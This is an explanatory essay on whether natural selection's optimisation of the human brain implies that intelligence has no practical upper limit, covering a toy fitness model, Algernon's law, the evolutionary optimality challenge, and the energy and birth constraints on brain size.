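# Does evolution's optimisation show that intelligence has no practical upper limit?

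## What the claim says and where it comes from

Natural selection produced human intelligence under tight constraints on energy, skull size and time. Since the 1960s writers have used this history to ask whether minds could be far more intelligent than the ablest humans, and whether intelligence has an upper limit that matters in practice. Some answer that such minds are possible and that any limit is too far above human intelligence to affect predictions or plans. Others take the long process of optimisation as a sign that humans are already close to the limit. A third group holds that nobody has established where the limit is.

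The usual example is the brain. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates that it runs on about 20 watts and has about 100 billion neurons, none of which fires more than a few hundred times a second. The brain also has to fit inside a skull that can pass through the birth canal, and according to an essay in the review *Inference*, human babies do reach the canal's size limits. Thought itself doesn't seem to require these limits on power and size. A supercomputer can fill a warehouse and draw many thousands of times as much power as a brain.

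Intelligence here means the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of situations. Carlsmith uses the word more narrowly, for skill at planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, and explicitly does not equate it with achieving objectives. The two senses can differ because a much better reasoner may do only slightly better at a task whose outcome depends on chance or on facts nobody has. Fitness, the quantity that natural selection raises, is expected success in passing on genes.

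A ceiling is the highest level of intelligence that a mind can reach under stated conditions. The ceiling in principle is the highest level that logic and physics allow, however many resources that takes. The practical ceiling is the highest level reachable with energy, matter, data and engineering that someone could actually obtain. Headroom is the distance between the most intelligent humans and the ceiling, so its size depends on which ceiling is meant. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives two reasons why the two ceilings may be far apart. The best possible silicon chip may fall well short of what physics allows per unit of resources, and the best possible neural network (a program that learns by adjusting weighted connections) may fall well short of the best mind that the same amount of computing could support.

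Intelligence has no agreed unit, so "far" has no agreed meaning. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) illustrates this with chess. If the optimal chess program has an intelligence of 1, every real program scores below 1, and a program at 0.9 can gain at most 0.1. Whether that gain is trivial or enormous depends on how much it would improve the program's results in play, which can't be read from the score alone.

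### The argument in four steps

Its proponents word the argument from evolution in various ways, but most versions have this structure:

1. Natural selection favoured brains that were cheap to run and small enough for birth.
2. It favoured them for their contribution to reproduction, and intelligence counted only so far as it helped.
3. Minds that people design need not meet the same limits or serve the same end.
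4. So minds far more intelligent than humans are possible.

The first two steps explain why human intelligence stopped where it did without appealing to a general limit on minds. Selection moves a trait towards its fitness optimum, the level at which a slight increase would lose as much fitness as it gains, and that level need not be close to the highest attainable. The third step widens the range of possible minds. Among minds that could run on 20 watts inside a skull, there is a highest attainable level of intelligence, and humans are at or below it. Removing those restrictions leaves all these minds possible and adds many others, so the highest attainable level cannot fall. It rises if at least one of the restrictions was limiting intelligence.

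Steps 1 to 3 don't establish how much it rises, so they don't support the word "far" in step 4.

### Three claims of different strength

The weak claim is that some minds could be more intelligent than any human. It follows from the premises, given the modest further assumption that more energy, more space or a better aim would have produced somewhat more intelligence. Even speed might be enough. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) imagined a mind equivalent to a human one but running much faster. It would have no ideas that a human could not have, but it could do years of thinking while its human counterpart considered a single question, which is an advantage for most goals with a deadline. Few people in the debate deny the weak claim.

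The middle claim is that the practical ceiling is far above human level. Supporting it requires knowing the returns, meaning how much intelligence each additional unit of hardware or improvement in design adds, and whether anyone could build the result. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a passage in which Nick Bostrom argues that returns are high. He notes that human brains are about three and a half times the size of chimpanzee brains, and that the difference in intellectual and technological achievement is immense. Machines permit far larger changes in computing resources and architecture, so he expects the consequences would probably be more profound still. The comparison is evidence about returns between ape and human level, but above that level they could continue at the same rate or flatten.

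Vinge himself thought that a "strongly" superhuman mind would have to differ from ours in more than clock rate. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand subjective years, would ever arrive at a human insight. If he is right, figures for how much faster transistors are than neurons only partly support the middle claim.

The strong claim is that intelligence has no practical ceiling, or none near enough to affect any forecast or plan. The first half goes further than most enthusiasts do. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book about machine intelligence, puts the ceiling at whatever physics allows. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of what might follow human-level AI, argues that superintelligence does not imply omnipotence, and that progress far beyond the human level would not guarantee a cure for ageing or a shell of solar collectors around a star. The second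 half is more defensible, but its meaning depends on the forecast or plan. A ceiling too distant to affect a ten-year budget could matter a great deal to a projection of the next thousand years. Someone can therefore accept every premise above, and the middle claim too, and still reject the strong one.

### The opposite conclusion from the same fact

Selection has had hundreds of millions of years to work on nervous systems. If some small rearrangement of neurons gave much more intelligence with few drawbacks, animals with it should have prospered and passed it on. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg generalised this idea as the evolutionary optimality challenge: if a change would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved it? People who hold the near-ceiling view see the fact that we haven't evolved such changes as a sign that few remain, and think humans are already close to the practical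 ceiling.

Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, tried to show this by calculation. A bigger brain needs longer connections, thicker fibres to keep signals fast, and more blood vessels to carry off heat, all of which compete for the same space. They estimated that, after accounting for these demands, a brain of four times the volume would gain only about 15 percent, and one of eight times the volume would do worse. They concluded that humans may be near the highest intelligence achievable with "current cellular carbon technology".

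That last phrase limits the claim considerably. Cochrane and colleagues describe silicon computers as a competitor whose capability is growing exponentially, so their paper does not put humans near the practical ceiling for all kinds of minds. Their measure of intelligence is also narrow. It counts how much memory a system can compare with its present situation in a given time and how fast information comes in, but leaves out whether the system uses clever methods to choose a response. A brain of the same size with better methods would score no higher, even though such gains are among those in dispute.

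Douglas Fox made a similar case for a general audience in *The Limits of Intelligence*, published in Scientific American, and in a later version, *The Physical Limits to Genius*. Fox supposes that evolution, or surgeons, could solve the problem of the birth canal. More neurons, or faster communication between them, would then seem an obvious way to increase intelligence, but several lines of research suggest that physical limits would soon block it. Although these are still limits on neurons, they would make the birth canal a poor example for proponents of the argument from evolution, because removing that constraint would gain little.

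The near-ceiling view also requires that other materials face similar difficulty at about the same level, or that the difficulty lies in the world and not in the brain. Hutter raises the second possibility when he remarks that humans may already be near-optimal at achieving goals. He offers it as a "maybe", alongside the opposite possibility that humans are so low on the scale that progress beyond them would look like an explosion to an observer, even if there is a ceiling.

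The computer scientist Toby Walsh takes neither side. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he accepts that a thinking machine would have to obey physical law, and that its limits are likely to be much higher than the chemical and biological limits of brains. But he suggests that intelligence may also have limits that emerge from the behaviour of complex systems. His example is Dunbar's number, a limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships in human groups, inferred from the correlation between brain size and group size in primates. Walsh sees no reason to think that humans are at or close to the limits of intelligence, or that those limits must be far beyond us. Dunbar's number varies with brain size, so it looks more like a limit on particular brains than on intelligence. Walsh's position doesn't depend on this example, though, because anyone who thinks the returns to further intelligence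 are unknown would reach the same conclusion. People also disagree about which side should have to produce the evidence.

### From Good to Carlsmith

The British statistician I. J. Good made an early form of the argument in 1962. He observed that evolution had spent only about a million years on creatures in human form, a small fraction of its total time. He inferred that the main difficulty was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would, he suggested, cost many times as much, but one that matched a baby Newton "and better" would cost only a small percentage more than that. This reasoning uses the time evolution took over a step as a guide to how hard the step is. It also depends on the assumption that the cost does not rise sharply just past Newton's level, which people who hold the near-ceiling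 view dispute.

Three years later, Good (1965) published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the paper that most later writers cite. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". His argument starts with a machine defined as far above the human level, so it assumes that intelligence can extend that far.

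Vinge presented the idea at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. He wrote that if machines can equal humans, there is little doubt that someone will build more intelligent ones shortly afterwards, and that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how he might be wrong. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, which would have put the computers of 1992 as much as ten orders of magnitude short of the brain, and hardware progress might level off because engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work. Engineering would then set a practical limit well below any imposed by physics.

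*Plenty of Room Above Us* ties the idea to evolution most directly. Its thesis is that the human level is "not a natural plateau for intelligence" and reflects accidents such as slow neurons and the width of a primate's pelvis. Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called humans probably the "stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He argued that we filled that niche because we got there first, not because we were optimally adapted to it. This is persuasive about the bottom of the scale. Intelligence rose slowly and civilisation followed quickly, so the first species to cross the threshold is probably only a little above it. The argument doesn't show how far above us the top is, and Bostrom did not claim to know. *Superintelligence 5*, the notes of an online reading group, summarises his third chapter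 as making the middle claim but not the strong one: nobody knows how intelligent a biological or synthetic mind can be, but we can be confident that synthetic minds can far exceed biological ones.

Carlsmith gives the clearest modern version of the claim. He writes that human cognitive abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit". Human thinking, even in groups and with the help of technology, depends on a brain with a fixed budget of cells, energy, signalling speed, memory and bandwidth. Some possible minds escape some or all of these constraints, and he thinks it "seems very likely" that they could learn, reason and solve problems much better than humans can. He finds further support in the differences in ability among humans and between species, and in machines that already match or beat people at particular tasks. He states the opening claim without qualification but presents the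 inference behind it as probable. The constraints show that the brain is limited, but Carlsmith's judgement that lifting them would bring a large gain relies on the differences in ability and the performance of machines.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a more recent online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further and argues that machines could get near the physical limits that brains fall short of. In its worked example, transistors switch billions of times a second and the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times, so a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person even if it needed a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural spike. This is a minimum estimate of the speed that hardware allows, and it assumes somebody has found the right computations to run. Because the calculation is only about speed, it doesn't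 answer Vinge's question about the dog.

### What depends on the answer

Forecasts of AI's long-run effects assume some figure for headroom, even if they don't state it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers how much AI research effort would grow in the decade after it matches human research effort. The answer depends on two guesses: how close AI already is to that point, and how much room remains for rapid improvement. In the conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million times over the decade. In the aggressive scenario, it grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred trillion times. The scenarios differ in more than headroom, since the aggressive one also assumes that AI speeds up its own development. Research effort is also an amount of work, which need not translate into a level of intelligence. Still, a low ceiling would rule out much of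 the range between the two scenarios.

Where the upper limit lies also affects what a forecaster can assume about the machines. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* criticises the habit of assuming that self-improvement would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then modelling the resulting machine as perfectly rational or all-knowing. Improvement might stall much earlier, at the limits of a type of chip or a family of algorithms, and different explosions might then end at different levels.

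Safety planning needs only a weaker claim. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts a "no human ceiling" assumption, which is that AI capability at a task will not stop improving when it equals that of the most capable human. People must therefore find ways to supervise systems more capable than themselves, with help from AI as it improves. This applies however far above human level the limit lies, but forecasting what such systems could eventually do requires an estimate of that distance.

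## What natural selection optimises, and what follows for intelligence

One way to estimate how far human intelligence is from any upper limit is to examine natural selection, which set the human level. Selection stops raising intelligence when a further increase would no longer improve fitness, and that point depends on what organisms give up for greater intelligence as well as on what brains can do.

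### A worked example

A toy model makes this precise. Let x be an animal's intelligence on an arbitrary scale, and suppose that its fitness W is

W(x) = 10 ln(x) − cx

The first term is the fitness that intelligence adds. Because it is a logarithm, each doubling of x adds the same amount, about 6.9, so this benefit keeps growing but ever more slowly. The second term is the fitness that intelligence takes away, c for each unit. As x increases, the first term grows at the rate 10/x and the second at the rate c. Fitness therefore rises while 10/x is greater than c, falls once it is smaller, and peaks at x = 10/c.

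With c = 2, the optimum level of intelligence is x = 5. Fitness there is about 6.09, against 5.86 at x = 4 and 5.92 at x = 6, so animals with more or less intelligence leave fewer descendants and the population stays at the optimum. If each unit of intelligence reduces fitness by a tenth as much, so that c = 0.2, the optimum rises to 50, even though the range of possible minds is the same.

Now suppose there is a ceiling at 6 because no arrangement of this animal's tissue can do better. With c = 2 the population still settles at 5, and a biologist who measured that 5 could not tell whether the ceiling was at 6 or at 600, or whether there was one at all. With c = 0.2 the population would climb to 6 and stop, and only then would the observed level be the ceiling. An optimum alone therefore does not locate a ceiling, but observing how the population responds to a change in c would help. If c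 fell from 2 to 1, a population with no ceiling would move from 5 to 10, while one with a ceiling at 6 would stop at 6.

The fitness lost to greater intelligence need not rise in a straight line. It may rise steeply as tissue approaches a physical limit, and the optimum would then partly reflect that limit. We would have to measure the loss to find out whether it does, because selection would stop in either case. The fact that selection stopped doesn't support the middle claim either, since selection can stop just below a low ceiling or far below a high one.

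### Algernon's law

If humans are at an optimum, any enhancement to the brain should be expected to have drawbacks. In *Algernon's Law*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996) put this as a rule: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." He reasoned that the human brain had expanded recently and that the major mutations open to it seemed to have occurred already, so any simple mutation that would greatly increase intelligence but has not spread must have side effects that outweigh the benefit.

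The law is about genes, but people soon interpreted it more broadly. In a mailing-list exchange that Yudkowsky (1997) quotes in *Nootropics and Algernon's Law*, one participant claimed that the law forbids drugs that improve thinking without side effects. Another, Michael Bowling, replied that it doesn't limit how much a person's intelligence can increase, and implies only that the increase puts the fitness of that person's genes at risk. The toy model supports Bowling's reading. With c = 2, an animal at x = 8 is 60 percent more intelligent on the model's scale than one at the optimum, but its fitness is about 4.8, compared with 6.09 at the optimum.

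Yudkowsky listed some exceptions. People can use computers, which played no part in evolution. They can combine changes that would each be harmful alone but that compensate for one another. They may also want things that do not help their genes spread. He proposed diverting neurons from some abilities to others, which would produce specialists with a few blind spots. Such specialists would have fared badly in the ancestral environment, where exceptional skill at chess would not have protected them from predators, but they might solve problems that nobody else could.

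The essayist Gwern Branwen later used the law to question whether most of the drugs and supplements that people take to sharpen their thinking work, and listed exceptions that might allow a few of them to. For instance, if a shortage of calories kept brains small, a person with plenty to eat could now support a brain that uses more energy.

Yudkowsky's earliest wording held that if a simple operation could raise intelligence, the same change would long ago have occurred as a mutation. He later regarded this version as a product of his reckless youth. It assumes that genes can easily produce any change a surgeon can easily make, but a surgeon can implant a device that no genome could build. He remained cautious about upgrading brains because each part evolved to work with the other parts as they are. Enlarging one part may therefore upset the rest, even if it is the frontal cortex, whose growth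 did much to separate us from chimpanzees.

Experiments give this caution some support. *Why Aren't We Smarter Already* (Hills and Hertwig, 2011) points out that extra NMDA receptors (molecules on neurons that help to form memories) in one region of the brain would improve memory, and asks why such a seemingly trivial change has not already evolved. One possible answer is that better memory has drawbacks. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) reports that mice engineered to have better memories were also more sensitive to pain. Hills and Hertwig add that drugs often improve performance only up to a certain dose, beyond which it declines.

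*Why Aren't We Smarter Already?*, the Association for Psychological Science's public summary of that paper, presents it as a warning that there are limits on how smart humans can get. It compares intelligence to height, which is limited because most hearts could not pump blood to the head of a person eight feet tall. The comparison suits evidence from living bodies, but that evidence does not establish limits on intelligence outside them, just as the human heart does not limit how tall a building can be.

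### Three answers to the optimality challenge

Algernon's law is a reason to look for a hidden drawback, and the evolutionary optimality challenge adds a method for deciding when to expect one. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) accept that evolution has built systems far more complex than any human engineer has managed. They propose three ways in which evolution differs from a great engineer, each of which could let human engineers do better: changed trade-offs, value discordance and evolutionary restrictions. If none of these explains why an improvement did not evolve, we should suspect that it will backfire. The chapter is about medical enhancement of humans, but all three also bear on intelligence in general.

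**Changed trade-offs.** Conditions have changed since the human brain evolved, which lowers c in the toy model, so the optimum may have moved. Food was scarce for most of human history, a large head made birth dangerous, and a longer childhood carried far more risk than it does today. Bostrom and colleagues therefore think that a treatment that moderately increased brain growth in the womb, or slightly prolonged it in infancy, could meet the challenge.

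The rewards have changed as well. Hunter-gatherers did not read or do formal mathematics, so evolution has done little to select specifically for either. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that fairly minor changes to the brain might greatly improve both, perhaps by weakening smell or navigation. A larger reward is like raising the 10 in the model. If it became 20, with c still at 2, the optimum would move from 5 to 10.

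The answer doesn't cover every improvement. In *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak*, Jan Brauner (2019) offers iodine supplements and coffee as counterexamples to the idea that simple changes to brain chemistry cannot help. Iodine supplements mostly correct a deficiency, so they restore normal function rather than improve on it. Coffee keeps people awake, but sleep has functions that biologists don't fully understand, so Bostrom and colleagues decline to call caffeine harmless. Neither example shows that a healthy brain can gain much without a drawback. Changed trade-offs make a good case for moderate gains in human brains, which is enough to support the weak claim.

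**Value discordance.** The traits that maximise fitness are not always the ones people value. For example, people want to control their reproduction, but selection would hardly have given them a way to turn off their fertility at will, so they use contraception. For intelligence, the mismatch is only partial. Planning, learning and reading other people's intentions presumably helped our ancestors survive, so selection would have improved these abilities. But until recently, proving theorems or designing microscopes did not increase anyone's reproductive success, so a brain that was perfect for raising fitness could still be poor at both.

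Bostrom and colleagues attach a condition to this answer. The person proposing the change should be able to name the loss of fitness and judge it worth accepting. Knowing only that fitness and human values differ is not enough, because an unidentified loss could be a serious illness that appears years later. The condition mostly does not apply to a computer program, because the program has no offspring and its designers choose what counts as success.

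**Evolutionary restrictions.** Evolution could not produce some improvements. It could not make tooth enamel out of diamond, and Bostrom and colleagues think it probably could not have produced high-performance silicon chips to assist neurons. Such a restriction explains why an ability is missing only if evolution could not have produced that ability another way. Speed on long calculations probably meets this condition, because neurons fire slowly and adding more of them doesn't help when each step depends on the one before. It is less clear that silicon offers anything comparable for judgement or invention.

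### Traps, delays and free riders

Evolution can also miss improvements that are possible with the materials it has. It works by small changes, each of which has to be beneficial on its own, so it can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse even though a larger set of changes would make them better. The human appendix may be an example. Losing it altogether would probably have helped our ancestors, but a smaller appendix is more prone to dangerous inflammation, so selection would have worked against shrinking it gradually.

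Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives the freely rotating wheel as another case. Wheels are highly efficient. One turns inside ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes fuel for cells, but they are almost unknown in larger structures because the intermediate stages are of little use. Engineers can picture the finished wheel and build it directly. Evolution might likewise be unable to reach a better arrangement of the brain if that required a dozen changes at once. We can't infer from this how much better that arrangement would be.

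Even an improvement that evolution can reach takes a long time to spread. Yudkowsky quotes two standard results for a new mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s. Its chance of spreading through the whole population is only about 2s, and if it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the size of the population. A mutation that raises fitness by 3 percent therefore has about a 6 percent chance of spreading. If it succeeds, it takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million, or about 22,000 years at 25 years per generation.

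Smaller advantages take much longer to spread. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a mutation with a 0.1 percent fitness advantage needs 9,200 generations, about 230,000 years, to go from 0.01 percent of a population to half of it. (They call the mutation recessive, but the figure fits one that helps even in a single copy. A recessive mutation that rare would take far longer.) A species whose surroundings change faster than this may never reach its optimum, and whether humans had reached theirs is an empirical question.

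Living in groups can also lower the level of intelligence at which selection stops. An inventor uses its own calories to run its brain, but the whole band can copy the invention, so individuals can save calories by relying on cleverer neighbours. Suppose that half the benefit of each animal's intelligence goes to other members of its group. In the toy model, its own benefit is then 5 ln(x), and with c = 2 selection stops at x = 2.5, although the group would do best if every member were at x = 5.

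Competition within a group can push a trait past the level that is best for the group. Peacocks would be better off as a species with shorter tails, but a male whose tail is shorter than his rivals' attracts fewer mates. If early humans chose clever partners, or competed for status by outwitting one another, intelligence could have risen too high for the good of the group in the same way.

### How soon civilisation followed

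Bostrom's remark about the "stupidest possible" species rests on timing. He argues that civilisation began so soon after people were first intelligent enough for it that humans are probably only just above the minimum. The dates allow a rough test. Yudkowsky puts about 1.8 million years between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. If intelligence rose steadily over that time, and people began to farm 10,000 years after they first became able to, they would have passed the minimum by about half a percent of the whole gain since *erectus*. If they had been able to farm for 200,000 years before they started, the figure would be 11 percent, which is still modest.

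The remark's weak point is its assumption that a lack of intelligence delayed farming. An unstable climate, sparse populations or a lack of accumulated knowledge might have delayed it for far longer, in which case the minimum intelligence for civilisation could be well below ours. Even if the remark is right, the toy model could have a civilisation threshold at 4.9, a population at 5 and a ceiling at either 6 or 600.

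The argument does make the near-ceiling view harder to defend. If human intelligence is just above the minimum that civilisation requires and just below the maximum that anyone could build, that minimum and maximum must be close together. They might be, but someone who holds the view needs a reason to expect it, and the evolutionary record doesn't provide one.

### Did intelligence become harder to improve?

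The fossil record may also contain evidence of how much intelligence each further round of selection added. If these returns had been falling steeply, each advance should have taken much longer than the last. Yudkowsky notes that about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and that the step from *erectus* to *sapiens* took a little over half as long. He concedes that three named fossils need not mark equal steps in ability. He therefore also points to brain sizes, throat shapes suited to speech, tools and campfires, which seem to him to have progressed at a steady or slightly accelerating pace.

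Selection on brains might have intensified during this period, which would hide a decline in returns. Scorpions compete partly on armour, but early humans competed increasingly on brains. Yudkowsky thinks selection almost certainly did intensify, so there is no need to suppose that returns increased. But he doesn't think returns could have declined steeply. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.01 percent has only one chance in 5,000 of spreading through the population, so if the advantage of each further improvement had shrunk towards nothing, the brain would have almost stopped evolving.

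Intense selection also has limits. If gene B helps only in animals that have gene A, selection can't favour B until A is common, however strong the pressure. Yudkowsky suggests that this is why human brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains rather than a new organ.

Yudkowsky's lower limit applies to fitness, however, not intelligence. A tiny improvement in thinking could lead to many more offspring if everyone wanted to mate with whoever seemed cleverest, and Yudkowsky allows that some of this may have happened. The evidence also ends at the human level. If the evolutionary optimum were 5 on some scale of intelligence, a population could progress steadily towards it even with a ceiling at 6.

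He also argues from how far ahead humans are. If intelligence had diminishing returns, the leading species should slow down and others should nearly catch up. Millions of species are poisonous, for example, and none has come to dominate by having vastly better poison. In intelligence, by contrast, chimpanzees have not developed even a simple language. One difficulty is that near rivals may have existed and died out. Neanderthals, whose brains were about as large as ours, disappeared only about 40,000 years ago.

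Even if returns to selection had fallen, engineers might not face the same difficulty. Yudkowsky argues that any step should be easier for them than for evolution, because they can plan ahead and reuse what they have learned. He says he would be astonished if engineers who had taken eighty years to build a machine as intelligent as *Homo erectus* needed another ninety to match *Homo sapiens*. Chimpanzee and human brains share most of their structure, so a team that could build all the older parts should not find the last addition so much harder.

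This is a reasonable argument about the path to human-level machines. It gives no guidance beyond that level, because evolution has produced nothing on Earth more intelligent than humans, so there is no record of evolution's difficulties there to compare with an engineer's.

### Observers always find that they evolved

All this evidence comes from a planet where intelligence did evolve, and nobody could have collected it anywhere else. If intelligent life arose on only one planet in a trillion, that planet's inhabitants would still find that evolution had produced them, and might conclude that producing intelligence was easy. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed this observer selection effect in 2012. The size of the correction it requires depends on disputed rules for reasoning about one's own existence, and some of those rules require no correction.

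Yudkowsky explains their main result with an example about lockpickers. Each must open five locks within five hours, though each lock takes longer than that on average. A few succeed by luck. For those few, a lock that averages 100 hours took no longer to open than one that averages ten.

An example with two locks shows why. Lock A takes between 0 and 200 hours to open and lock B between 0 and 20, with all times in each range equally likely. The chance of opening A in any given six-minute interval is 1 in 2,000, and for B it is 1 in 200. The chance that A takes between 1.5 and 1.6 hours and B takes between 0.4 and 0.5 is therefore 1 in 400,000, and it is the same if the two times are swapped. So if someone opened both locks in about two hours, the time spent on each doesn't show which was harder.

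If evolution had to pass several such hard steps, any observers who eventually evolved should find the steps spread about evenly through their planet's history, however difficult each one was. The origin of life and the rise of multicellular organisms are old enough to be candidates. The evolution of humans from *Australopithecus* was too quick to be a plausible candidate, and a hard step is unlikely even in the fifty million years or so between our mouse-like ancestors and us. So the selection effect mainly weakens inferences about the early stages. Our existence is poor evidence that evolution easily produces animals as capable as mice, but the later stages were probably about as difficult as they look.

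None of this applies to steps above the human level. A hard step might lie just beyond us, and we couldn't detect it from fossils or by correcting for observer selection, because evolution on Earth hasn't taken it. The selection effect also matters for the timing argument. Culture changes much faster than genes, so a species will probably ask these questions soon after it becomes able to. We should therefore expect to be near the minimum intelligence needed to ask them, however high the upper limit is.

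### Does evolution cap intelligence everywhere?

The writer James Miles (2024) argues in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, an essay in the magazine *Philosophy Now*, that evolution can never produce anything more intelligent than humans on any planet. He describes two ceilings on intelligence, the lower of which applies to animals without language. Clever animals are better at cheating one another, which limits the size of groups that depend on cooperation. So baboons usually live in groups of at most a couple of hundred, and chimpanzees rarely in groups above a hundred. Advanced thought requires teaching, writing and a division of labour among far more individuals. Miles, drawing on the biologist John Maynard Smith, argues that humans got past this ceiling through a very rare evolutionary transition that brought language.

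Miles derives the upper limit from that success. He argues that once shared ideas hold a group together, natural selection no longer has anything to act on, so evolution cannot make its members any more intelligent. He concludes that extraterrestrials, if they exist, have an average IQ of about 100, as we do, though they may have better technology.

Some selection continued after culture began. Over the last 5,000 to 10,000 years, as Bostrom and colleagues note, it has spread the ability to digest milk in adulthood. Culture created this selection, because people had taken up dairy farming. Intelligence might be an exception, but Miles would need evidence specifically about intelligence. He also gives no good reason why every species would cross the threshold at the same level of intelligence. A species that needed larger brains for some other purpose, or whose groups took longer to form,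 could be well above our level when its culture began.

Even if Miles is right that selection on intelligence ends wherever culture starts, the level at which it ends need not be the highest that minds can reach. Selection would stop as soon as a species became clever enough for civilisation, so each such species would stay close to that minimum. Bostrom describes humans this way, as the stupidest species that could have managed civilisation. In the toy model, if selection ends when the population reaches 5, the population stays near 5 whether or not there is a ceiling at 6.

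Miles's argument doesn't extend to designed minds, because engineers can keep selecting for intelligence after natural selection has stopped doing so. He makes little attempt to extend it. When he discusses AI, he mentions human-level "and beyond" as the goal of research and doesn't say that his ceilings rule it out. He fears that machines developed through competition would lack compassion, as he thinks nearly all animals do. He writes at one point that we are the smartest beings the universe can produce "naturally", and at another that intellects much higher than ours cannot exist in it. Only the first follows from his premises, because a species that edited its own genes, or built machines more intelligent than itself, would pass his upper ceiling without natural selection.

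## What held human brains back

Biologists have measured several of the constraints that kept human brains at the size best suited to survival and reproduction. Our ancestors had to feed their brains and give birth to babies with large heads, and the physics of nerve cells reduced the benefit of a larger brain. Better food can remove some of these constraints, but others would remain in any brain made of neurons.

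### The price of a neuron

The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its resting energy. Other primates' brains use about 9 percent. In human newborns the figure is 65 percent, according to Fox's article in Scientific American.

One explanation was that human neurons need unusually large amounts of energy. In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (2011), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel tested this by comparing published measurements of glucose use in awake mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and humans with neuron counts for the same species. Humans had about 1,200 times as many neurons as mice, yet glucose use per neuron varied by only 40 percent across the six species. On average, a billion neurons used about 6 kilocalories a day.

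*The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (2012) reports that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, fewer than the 100 billion neuroscientists had become used to. At 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, the brain needs about 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 watts. Our brains use so much energy because they contain so many neurons, each of which uses about as much as a mouse's.

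Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, used the energy needs of neurons to calculate how long an ape would have to eat each day to support a human brain. From the weights and feeding times of 11 primate species, they estimated that an animal weighing M kilograms takes in about 25.4 × M^0.526 kilocalories per hour of feeding. Its body needs about 70 × M^0.75 kilocalories a day, plus 6 for every billion neurons. The body's needs rise faster with weight than its intake does, so a very heavy ape has little energy left for its brain.

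A 70-kilogram person needs about 1,690 kilocalories a day for the body and 516 for the brain. On an ape's raw diet, that person would take in about 237 kilocalories an hour and have to feed for 9.3 hours a day. Gorillas average nearly 8 hours and reach 10 only in extreme conditions. In Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel's model, no primate could support more than 113 billion neurons, even by feeding for 10 hours a day. They concluded that our ancestors escaped this limit by cooking, probably from *Homo erectus* onwards.

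Other researchers doubt the role of cooking. Karin Isler, who studies the evolution of brain size, told National Geographic in *Why don't apes have bigger brains?* that the argument rests mainly on gorillas, which have to eat for longer because they live largely on leaves. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues, 2016) presents a similar model in which intake per hour doesn't depend on body weight. In that model, a gorilla that went from 110 to 100 kilograms could support about 60 billion neurons instead of 33 billion on the same food. In the original model, the same trade of body weight for neurons would lengthen its feeding day from about 8.6 hours to 9.0, because a lighter ape also takes in less food per hour.

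Cornélio and colleagues also note that the first clear evidence that people controlled fire is at most 790,000 years old, whereas *Homo ergaster* already had a brain about twice the size of a chimpanzee's more than a million years ago. Earlier hearths may not have survived. If cooking did not supply the energy, meat and fat may have. Either way, a better diet relaxed the limit. Anyone with enough to eat today could fuel another 86 billion neurons with one extra meal a day. Diet therefore helps to explain why ape brains stayed small, but we cannot infer from it how intelligent a well-fed brain could become.

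### Birth

The traditional explanation for the size of a newborn's head is the obstetrical dilemma, the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn's name for a conflict between walking and childbirth. Upright walking favoured a compact pelvis, while large brains needed a wide birth canal. Human babies are therefore born with immature brains, on average 28 percent of the size of their mothers', compared with 43 percent in other primates.

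In 2012 Holly Dunsworth and colleagues proposed that the mother's metabolism sets the limit instead. They argued that labour begins when the fetus needs more energy than the mother can sustain, at about 2.1 times her resting rate before pregnancy. They took that threshold from a study of 12 British women. *Take it to the limit* (Cordey, Webb and Haeusler, 2023) pooled 12 studies of 303 women in eight countries. The highest average rates ranged from 1.86 to 2.39 times the resting rate, exceeding the proposed threshold in four studies. On average, the women's energy use kept rising towards birth instead of levelling off. Cordey and colleagues also calculated that a fetus would have to weigh 4.9 kilograms at 40 weeks for the mother to reach the threshold.

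Some of the pooled studies had fewer than ten women, and two had no measurements from before pregnancy, so Cordey and colleagues substituted averages from elsewhere. Still, the data make it unlikely that a metabolic maximum alone determines when birth happens. The mother's energy could still limit brain growth after birth, because she feeds the child. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* concludes that the evidence from apes and humans supports a link between brain size and the energy a mother can provide early in her child's development.

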